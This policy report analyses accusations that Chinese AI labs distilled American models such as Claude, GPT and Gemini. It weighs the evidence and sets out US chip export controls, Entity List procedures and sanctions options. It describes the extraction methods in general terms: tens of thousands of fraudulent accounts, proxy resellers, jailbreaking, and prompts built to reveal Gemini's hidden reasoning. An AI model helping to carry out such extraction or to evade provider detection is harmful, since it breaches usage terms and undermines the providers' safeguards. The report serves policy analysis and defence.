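# Restricting US model and chip access for foreign labs that break usage terms

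## Background: how foreign labs use American models and chips

Chinese AI companies use both American models and American-designed chips. They query the models over the internet, and some have trained their own models on the replies. Many of the chips they train on are in data centres outside China. US officials and AI companies say that several Chinese labs used the replies in breach of contract, and during 2026 members of Congress and policy researchers proposed ways to cut such labs off from the models, the chips or both. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department instead restricted chip rentals by companies based in certain countries, whether or not those companies had trained on American models' replies.

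### Distillation and the terms that forbid it

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). For example, a developer might ask the teacher what a customer pays if a shop cuts an $80 price by 25 per cent and then adds 10 per cent tax. The teacher replies that a quarter of 80 is 20, which leaves 60, and a tenth of 60 is 6, so the customer pays $66. The developer saves the question and answer and collects thousands more such pairs. In training, the student predicts each saved answer a fragment of a word at a time, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the student's internal numbers to make the teacher's wording slightly more probable. A single pair has almost no effect, but after thousands the student tends to lay out its working as the teacher does, even on new problems.

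*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes a case at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They needed few examples because Qwen2.5-72B was already capable and o1's answers only had to refine it.

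Besides worked answers, a model can produce grades and reconstructed reasoning that are useful for training another model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described both uses in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese labs of such attacks. Some prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could be used as the reward signal in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model makes attempts and an automatic score determines which ones are reinforced. Other prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it.

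Distillation does not give a student model everything the teacher can do, and training the student still takes computing power. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo that favours government action, concedes that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and sometimes bring no improvement.

Distillation is a lawful and common technique. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Anthropic calls the technique legitimate. US companies restrict a particular use of it by contract, through the usage terms that customers accept when they open an account. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* gives the customer ownership of the output but bans using it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. It makes two exceptions. A customer may build models that mainly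 sort or classify data, so long as it does not distribute or sell them, and may fine-tune models that OpenAI provides. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has the same ban, subject to a "Permitted Exception", and for individual users OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also prohibit extracting output by automated means.

Anthropic likewise forbids customers to train competing systems without its permission. It also does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A Chinese lab that distils Claude may therefore breach two restrictions, one on how customers use the output and one on who may be a customer. Adversarial distillation is distillation that breaks the model owner's terms, usually at large scale and through disguised accounts. In US bills, the term is "model extraction".

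Breaking a contract does not in itself violate export law. OpenAI's *Business Terms* allow it to suspend an account for repeated or material violations and to take a dispute to arbitration in San Francisco. Neither is likely to deter an overseas lab that signed up under false names. IAPS similarly argues that the labs presumably knew the terms and broke them because they expected the consequences to be trivial compared with the value of what they gained. This explains the interest in restricting access to chips, over which the US government has powers that a software company lacks.

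### The vocabulary of chip controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls on civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR apply to shipments leaving the United States, and also when a company in one foreign country sends a controlled item to another country or passes it to a new holder within the same country.

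A licence requirement means the seller must apply to BIS before shipping. Whether BIS approves depends largely on the review policy for the item and destination. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its facts, while under a presumption of denial they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve, which for most applicants is close to a ban.

Some requirements depend on the country. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the list includes China, and that for export-control purposes China includes Hong Kong. Macau is not on the list, so chip rules often refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau".

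Other requirements depend on the recipient. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive specified US-controlled items only with a licence. Officials can add an organisation when they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026.

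For chips there is also a measure of power, total processing performance (TPP). The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) comes to this:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count this as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP, so a manufacturer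 gains nothing by quoting a faster speed on smaller numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

A data-centre chip falls into the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced circuitry in square millimetres, so a chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets the density threshold if that circuitry covers about 270 square millimetres or less. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since newer designs perform more operations in the same space.

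BIS also measures whole data centres in TPP. Its November 2026 rule on rented computing applies above a total of 12,000,000 TPP, which is equivalent to 2,500 chips at the 4,800 threshold or about 570 chips with a TPP of 21,000 each.

### Buying, smuggling and renting

The United States bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. For the tier below, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review in January 2026. This tier covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. A TPP of 21,000 is therefore the ceiling for the chips that a Chinese lab can hope to buy openly. Under the policy, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what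 the maker ships to customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips over a network.

Oddly, the relaxation applies to chips going to China or Macau, but the presumption of denial remains if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre it owns in, say, Malaysia.

Smuggling avoids the licence altogether. Typically a buyer in a less restricted country orders the chips, declares a local data centre as the destination and then sends them on. The suspected case that drew most attention in 2026 concerns Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began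 investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had broken export controls, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal inquiry. Singapore's government confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

A Chinese lab can rent advanced chips without deceiving anyone about where they are. A company in a third country buys and installs the chips there, and the lab pays to use them over the internet. Lawyers call this remote access, and they call the country with the data centre the host country. The chips never enter China, and no Chinese company owns them. Ownership matters because, since November 2023, US rules have required a licence for advanced chips going to a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau, even when the company's premises are elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance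 Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, after exporters had asked whether it survived the collapse of a wider licensing scheme. A Chinese company would therefore need a licence to buy these chips for its own building in Malaysia, but it could rent time on chips that another company owned there.

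Mike Lawler, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, told Congress that remote access to chips gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US export controls, and the House passed his bill to extend the controls to remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued its own rule, which has been in force since 19 November 2026. Whether every rental before that date was lawful is in dispute. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

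### Why distillation became a chip issue

Access to models and access to chips are now discussed together because distillation can save computing power, which chip controls are meant to keep scarce. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal lies in paying once for the answer to a hard question and then reusing it. Copying a worked solution lets a lab skip most of the failed attempts its own model would make in finding one. IAPS cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have spent more than $18 billion since 2024 on computing for research and development. Supporters of restrictions conclude that a lab short of chips can partly make up for the shortage by querying American models, and that this weakens chip controls unless someone stops it.

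Anthropic also argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, so chip controls limit distillation too. Although this seems to conflict with its first argument, the two are compatible if distillation replaces only some of the computing a lab needs. How much it replaces therefore matters a good deal, and Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in the answer. It also maintains that the quick progress of Chinese labs owes much to American models, and that people have misread this progress as proof that chip controls fail.

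The public evidence on how much distillation has helped Chinese labs is mostly opinion. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. AsiaOne did not name any of the three. If the official is right, cutting off access to American models would achieve much of what chip controls were meant to achieve, whereas the other two sources' account implies that a lab would slow down only somewhat if it lost access to Claude.

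### Conduct tests and headquarters tests

A conduct test restricts a lab because of what it did. IAPS, for example, recommends that the government consider adding companies to the Entity List if they carry out unauthorised distillation. Such a measure could in principle apply to a lab in any foreign country that had distilled an American model this way, but it would not apply to a Chinese lab that had never done so.

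A headquarters test restricts a company because of where it, or its ultimate parent, is based. The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses this test. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. It covers a Chinese drug company that has never used Claude, but would not cover a French lab that copied Claude wholesale. The rule exempts only the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, and has no exemption based on a company's conduct.

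Basing restrictions on a lab's conduct gives it a reason to stop distilling, but someone must show who was behind the accounts. Basing them on where the lab is headquartered requires evidence about ownership, which can also be complicated, and the lab gains nothing by changing its behavior.

### Chronology

These are the main dates up to early December 2026, when the November rule was still open for public comment.

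- 15 January 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China.
- 23 February 2026: Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs of distilling Claude.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad need a licence.
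- July 2026: US officials raise distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and obtain no concrete commitments.
- September 2026: US authorities publicly accuse Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.
- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

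## Establishing that a lab broke the terms

To restrict a lab for its conduct, a government first needs proof of that conduct. In a distillation case, the accuser has to show that the queries came from the lab, that they broke the usage terms, and that the lab trained a model on the replies. The accuser also needs signs of unusual scale or deceit, because distillation is common and mostly lawful. American companies have the records of who sent which queries, but only the lab knows for certain what went into its training runs. None of the main accusations of 2026 includes public evidence of both the lab's queries and its training for the same campaign.

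### Who sent the queries

In February 2026 Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for roughly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1 per cent.

| Lab | Exchanges | Skills targeted | Anthropic's link to the lab |
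|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording replies on censored topics | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

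Anthropic said it had high confidence in each attribution. It had compared internet addresses and request metadata (the technical details that accompany each prompt), and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems. The links to individual staff are the strongest evidence, because a stranger would have little reason to leave a trail that matched a senior Moonshot employee. The behavioural evidence is weaker. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release, but many ordinary customers also switch quickly.

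Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic published its conclusions and an approximation of one prompt but no account records. It has a fair reason to withhold the records, since the details would show the labs what to hide next time. Anthropic shares technical indicators with cloud providers, other AI labs and the authorities, so US officials may have been able to check more than the public can.

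Resellers make it harder to attribute queries to a lab. Because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, the labs bought access through resellers' proxy services, which run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A single account could therefore carry a lab's queries, other customers' requests or both. Anthropic did not explain how it separated the labs' queries from the rest when it counted each lab's exchanges.

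OpenAI made its accusation in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026. In the memo, which Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo saw, OpenAI described "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" that reached its models through third-party routers disguising where the requests came from. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers noticed people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface. Three companies have thus connected DeepSeek's staff to suspicious traffic, but Microsoft's and OpenAI's observations are not fully independent, because Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI and was watching OpenAI's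 interface.

Google's disclosure differs in that it names no company or researcher. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google attributed such attempts in general to private companies and researchers around the world, and its discussion of distillation does not mention China. Mahmood (2026) nevertheless cited the report in written testimony to the House committee to support the statement that all major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks.

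### What the government has added

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), he wrote that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Asia Times quotes him describing "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a model's restrictions).

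Kratsios may have relied on intelligence or on what the companies had told him. His figure is close to the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic had reported two months earlier, and a State Department cable covered by TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* named the same three labs as Anthropic. If the government was relying on Anthropic's records, its memo gave the accusation more authority without adding evidence.

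In July, Kratsios made a more specific charge, alleging that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation, supposedly resulting in Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

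Moonshot employee Randy Xia replied that the timing made the accusation implausible, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and launch a frontier model in 15 days.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs alone. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's outputs in the last stage of training, since a developer can fine-tune a finished model in days. Fable also seems to have been available before July. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, mentions that the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, and that Anthropic then disabled access to them worldwide. Moonshot could have collected outputs before the shutdown.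 But it had little time either way, so Fable is unlikely to account for most of what K3 can do.

On 8 September, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most detailed official accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and estimated that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They also listed the American models that the labs had used. For instance, StepFun allegedly used versions of Claude and GPT-5 to improve the coding of its Step 4 model, and Z.AI allegedly used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

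For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies gave long lists of models and skills but did not explain how they had traced the queries to either company. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies said DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of that September. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. It updated both during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those later versions, but the period they gave cannot be right for every model on the list. This does not disprove the accusation, but a lab's lawyers would probably raise an error like this first.

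The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state's role, judging that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) stresses that the agencies described awareness, not direction, and qualified even that with "likely".

### Whether the queries broke the terms

Anthropic can establish a breach more easily than its competitors can. Because it bans Chinese customers, it only has to show that a Chinese lab used Claude, whatever the replies were for.

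However, a lab can break Anthropic's regional rule without distilling Claude. The agencies wrote that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to generate and check its own software. They also described Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. An engineer who asks Claude to fix a bug also adds to the number of exchanges. If a count of 13 million includes much of this use, it overstates how much training data the lab collected, even though every exchange may have broken the rule.

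Purpose matters more under OpenAI's terms, which ban using output to develop competing models, with exceptions. Whether an experimental model at a university competes with ChatGPT is debatable. Google forbids distillation from Gemini without permission but also sells distillation to its cloud customers, so an accuser would have to show that the customer lacked permission.

Sometimes there may be no contract to break. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. A lab can run it on its own machines without an OpenAI account, under a licence that allows commercial use and doesn't ban training competitors. Moonshot may well have broken the terms of the other models on the list, but its use of this one was probably lawful and within the licence.

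### Whether the replies went into training

A company that sees only the queries has to infer the customer's purpose. Anthropic gave the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

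Some requests are stronger evidence of a violation because they have few other uses. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic guesses that DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. Gemini received prompts telling it to think in the same language as the user's question. The questions covered so many kinds of task that Google suspected an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

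All of this is evidence that someone was collecting data suitable for training, but it doesn't show that a lab trained on that data. Anthropic came closest to showing this with MiniMax, because it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training and could follow events from data collection to launch. Even then, Anthropic saw only the queries and the finished product, and had to infer what happened in between.

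Chinese researchers' own papers show how they used the output of American models, which the American companies cannot see. The Reuters review of more than 300 documents, which AsiaOne published in November 2026, describes several cases besides the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project that used o1's answers. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

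An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers were training defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

The Alibaba paper is strong but limited evidence. In it, a company that competes with OpenAI said that it had trained models on OpenAI's output. But the description of a research method does not show whether the company used the same method for its main commercial models, how many queries it sent or what kind of account it used. Publishing the fact also involved little deceit. The papers suggest that many Chinese researchers regarded the practice as normal, at least until American companies began to object to it.

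### Scale and disguise

In a letter of 10 June 2026 to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab of the largest known attack of this kind on the company. Freifeld reported that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in the 45 days from 22 April to 5 June.

28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 25,000 accounts ≈ 1,150 exchanges per account

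1,150 exchanges ÷ 45 days ≈ 26 exchanges per account per day

A programmer who uses Claude all day could easily send 26 prompts, so the average account in this campaign would not have stood out by volume. Anthropic would have had to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike, which is why shared payment methods and synchronised timing matter as evidence. They are also signs of deceit, since an honest customer with that much work would normally open one large business account.

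Anthropic did not give the length of the replies, so the amount of text is a matter of assumption. At an average of 1,000 tokens per reply, or roughly 750 English words, the calculation is:

28.8 million replies × 1,000 tokens = 28.8 billion tokens

DeepSeek said in its V3 technical report that it used 14.8 trillion tokens for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. The replies Alibaba collected would come to about 0.2 per cent of that. The share would be 0.04 per cent if the average reply had only 200 tokens, and about 1 per cent if it had 5,000. Under any plausible assumption, the replies contain too little text to substitute for a pretraining set.

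The same 28.8 million exchanges would be a very large dataset for fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining and uses far fewer examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples, one thirty-sixth as many. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because coding agents work in many small steps. If a typical task took 30 exchanges, Alibaba would have collected 960,000 complete tasks. After discarding some as wrong or repetitive, it would still have had about as many examples as DeepSeek used.

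### How much distillation explains

The three security agencies went further than the US official who spoke to Reuters, calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop AI. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the volume of a campaign is a poor guide to how much a model gains from it.

*DeepSeek-R1*, the 2025 paper in which DeepSeek's researchers introduced the model, compares two ways of training Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized Alibaba model. The researchers put one copy through large-scale reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on R1's worked answers. On a hard American school mathematics contest, the first copy solved 47 per cent of the problems and the second 73 per cent. Learning from a stronger model was both cheaper and more effective, but the second copy still fell short of R1, which solved 80 per cent. The researchers concluded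 that surpassing the stronger model would probably take a better base model and more reinforcement learning.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how many examples a student model needs. They fine-tuned a version of the same Alibaba model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the student's mathematics scores rose sharply. Training on their full pool of 59,000 examples gave no better results overall. They suggest that pretraining had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples mainly taught it to use what it had learned.

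This makes the exchange counts hard to interpret. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might have helped it a lot if they were well chosen, and much of MiniMax's 13 million might have been redundant. The experiments also suggest that distillation most easily transfers ways of working through a problem and narrower skills, such as the languages and planning in the Alibaba and Meituan papers. A student model has to get its broad knowledge mainly from pretraining, which still takes many chips.

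Both experiments used mid-sized student models and relied heavily on mathematics tests, whereas the campaigns Anthropic described concentrated on coding and tool use, which limits how far the results carry over. To measure the effect on a leading Chinese model, someone would have to train it twice, with and without the American outputs. Only the lab that built the model could do that, and it has no reason to publish the result.

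The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3's training cost misleading, saying it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek stated at the time that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that it understates what V3 cost to develop, but that doesn't show how much of the difference came from distillation.

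The public evidence better supports the two people who told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, the co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of the practice, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. Kratsios himself has argued that distilled models' abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who distilled OpenAI's o1 also warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

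### The answers from China

Beijing has denied the accusations in general terms. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang accused the United States of deliberately attacking Chinese progress in AI, according to The Next Web. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

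The companies have mostly kept quiet. The Next Web reported that none of the six the agencies named responded to requests for comment, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters about Anthropic's letter in June. Xia's remark about Kimi K3 is an exception, though it came from a member of Moonshot's team on social media. A company that may face sanctions has good reason to say little, so silence is not an admission. But it leaves the details of the American claims about who ran the accounts largely uncontested.

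### How an accusation could be wrong

A lab could end up with a model that resembles Claude or ChatGPT without having queried either one. For example, a proxy service that resells access to Claude could save its customers' prompts and Claude's replies, then sell them as training data. The lab that bought the data might know where it came from, but the accounts would belong to the reseller and the prompts would have come from its customers.

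A lab can also get a model's outputs from a public dataset. The *s1* researchers released their 1,000 examples openly, so anyone can train a model on Gemini's reasoning without agreeing to Google's terms. Even if the person who first collected such a dataset broke a contract, people who later download it have not necessarily done so.

The open web also contains much text written by AI models. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately. A lab that had included them deliberately would say the same, but the explanation is plausible for any developer that collects web pages on this scale. Alongside the charge of distillation, Mahmood told the House committee that DeepSeek had described using external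 data to improve R1. Such data can come from many sources other than an American company's model.

For these reasons, a model's behavior is weak evidence against the lab that built it. If a model's output identifies it as ChatGPT, an observer can conclude little more than that the model somehow learned from ChatGPT's text.

Account records are better evidence, because neither a public dataset nor a web page would produce a stream of prompts that can be traced to the lab's own researchers. These records can still mislead, since an employee might use Claude privately or for a side project the lab doesn't know about, and a few such accounts would look much like part of a larger campaign. This mistake becomes less likely as more employees are linked to the accounts and their prompts look more alike. It is most likely with small operations, where the provider has only a handful of accounts to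 examine.

Treating distillation itself as suspect can also lead to mistakes. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* urges policymakers not to confuse legitimate methods of developing models, such as distillation, with misappropriation. Nvidia sells chips to a wide range of AI developers and gains from light regulation, but the concern is reasonable. The security agencies recommended that American companies quietly alter their replies to suspected distillers. The Next Web pointed out that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would then get worse answers and have no way of knowing it.

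## Choosing the legal measure against a named lab

The US government needs less proof to restrict trade with a foreign company than to convict it of a crime. Officials may rely on classified intelligence or on an American company's private account records, and they can cut off a lab's supplies without showing that it trained a model on the replies it collected. The gaps in the public evidence are therefore a weak legal obstacle. They matter more to the choice of measure, because a mistaken listing deprives a company of some supplies, while a mistaken freeze on its property can shut it out of dollar transactions.

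Existing law provides three measures. BIS can put a lab on the Entity List. The President can block the lab's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides sanctions for the theft of trade secrets. Two 2026 bills, H.R. 8283 in the House and the BLADE Act in the Senate, would add a formal process for identifying distillers.

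| Measure | Trigger | Who decides | Proof needed | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Activity contrary to US security or foreign policy | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | Unlicensed supply of US-controlled items | Payments, investment, most computing rented abroad |
| IEEPA blocking | A foreign threat that the President declares an emergency | President, then usually the Treasury | Reason to believe the lab meets the criteria in the President's order | Nearly all dealings with Americans | Foreign companies' dealings with the lab, unless the order penalises them too |
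| 2022 Act | Knowing part in, or benefit from, significant trade-secret theft that threatens the US | President | Findings of theft, knowledge and threat | Depends on which of twelve sanctions the President picks | Distillation, if a model's outputs are not trade secrets |
| H.R. 8283 (bill) | A "model extraction attack", or supplying fraudulent accounts | Commerce identifies, the Entity List committee votes, the President may sanction | Circumstantial evidence of purpose is enough | Nothing automatically | Outputs bought from others, copying of open-weight models |
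| BLADE Act (bill) | A foreign model extraction attack | The executive branch | Identification by the executive branch | Whatever Commerce and the Treasury choose to impose | Whether they impose anything |

### How BIS lists a company

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. They can add a company by majority vote, without giving it a hearing beforehand. BIS then publishes the company's name in the Federal Register, along with the items that need a licence and the policy for reviewing applications.

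Removing a lab from the list takes a unanimous vote, so one department can keep it there after the others are satisfied that it has stopped distilling, unless more senior officials overrule that department. This makes a promise of removal less credible.

The committee could probably list the accused labs on the existing evidence. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026) argues that the standard for listing is fairly low and that the documented use of tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts appears to meet it. The article compares the labs with Zhipu AI, which BIS listed in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation through AI, and describes the facts about distillation as more specific.

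### What a listing adds when chips already need a licence

A Chinese lab cannot freely buy advanced chips even if BIS has never listed it. The table compares the lab's position before and after a listing that covers all items subject to the EAR and carries a presumption of denial.

| What the lab wants | Before a listing | After a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200 | Presumption of denial | No change |
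| H200-class chips sent from the United States to China | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial |
| The same chips for its own building in Malaysia | Presumption of denial | No change |
| Ordinary servers and network equipment | Often no licence needed | Presumption of denial |
| Chips rented in a foreign data centre | The remote-access rule applies | Little change from the listing itself |

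Among advanced chips, a listing would mainly change how BIS treats the H200 class. Under the January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them. It must also list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. The policy relaxes the presumption of denial only for chips exported from the United States, so the presumption still applies if a distributor in another country wants to send the same chips on to China.

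None of these conditions concerns distillation. Officials could count a lab's conduct against it when reviewing an application, but the policy does not require them to. A listing would restore the presumption of denial for that lab, as Just Security points out.

A listed lab would also lose access to H200s that a Chinese cloud company had imported under a licence granted under the January policy. That policy requires the buyer to screen out certain remote users, including parties restricted under part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List.

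Cutting off such chips may have little effect at present. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips. A listing for all items would stop the lab from buying these less advanced chips, and much ordinary American equipment and software, without a licence.

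Whether a listing affects foreign-made goods depends on the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies the EAR to an item made abroad if the item, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of specified American technology or software. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, and BIS uses one version of the rule to control those chips when they go to China or to a Chinese company elsewhere. An ordinary listing does not extend the rule further, but BIS can add a footnote to a company's entry that applies a broader version to that company. With the footnote for supercomputing and AI, a lab might need a licence even for a modest processor designed by a Chinese firm and made in a Taiwanese factory on American machines.

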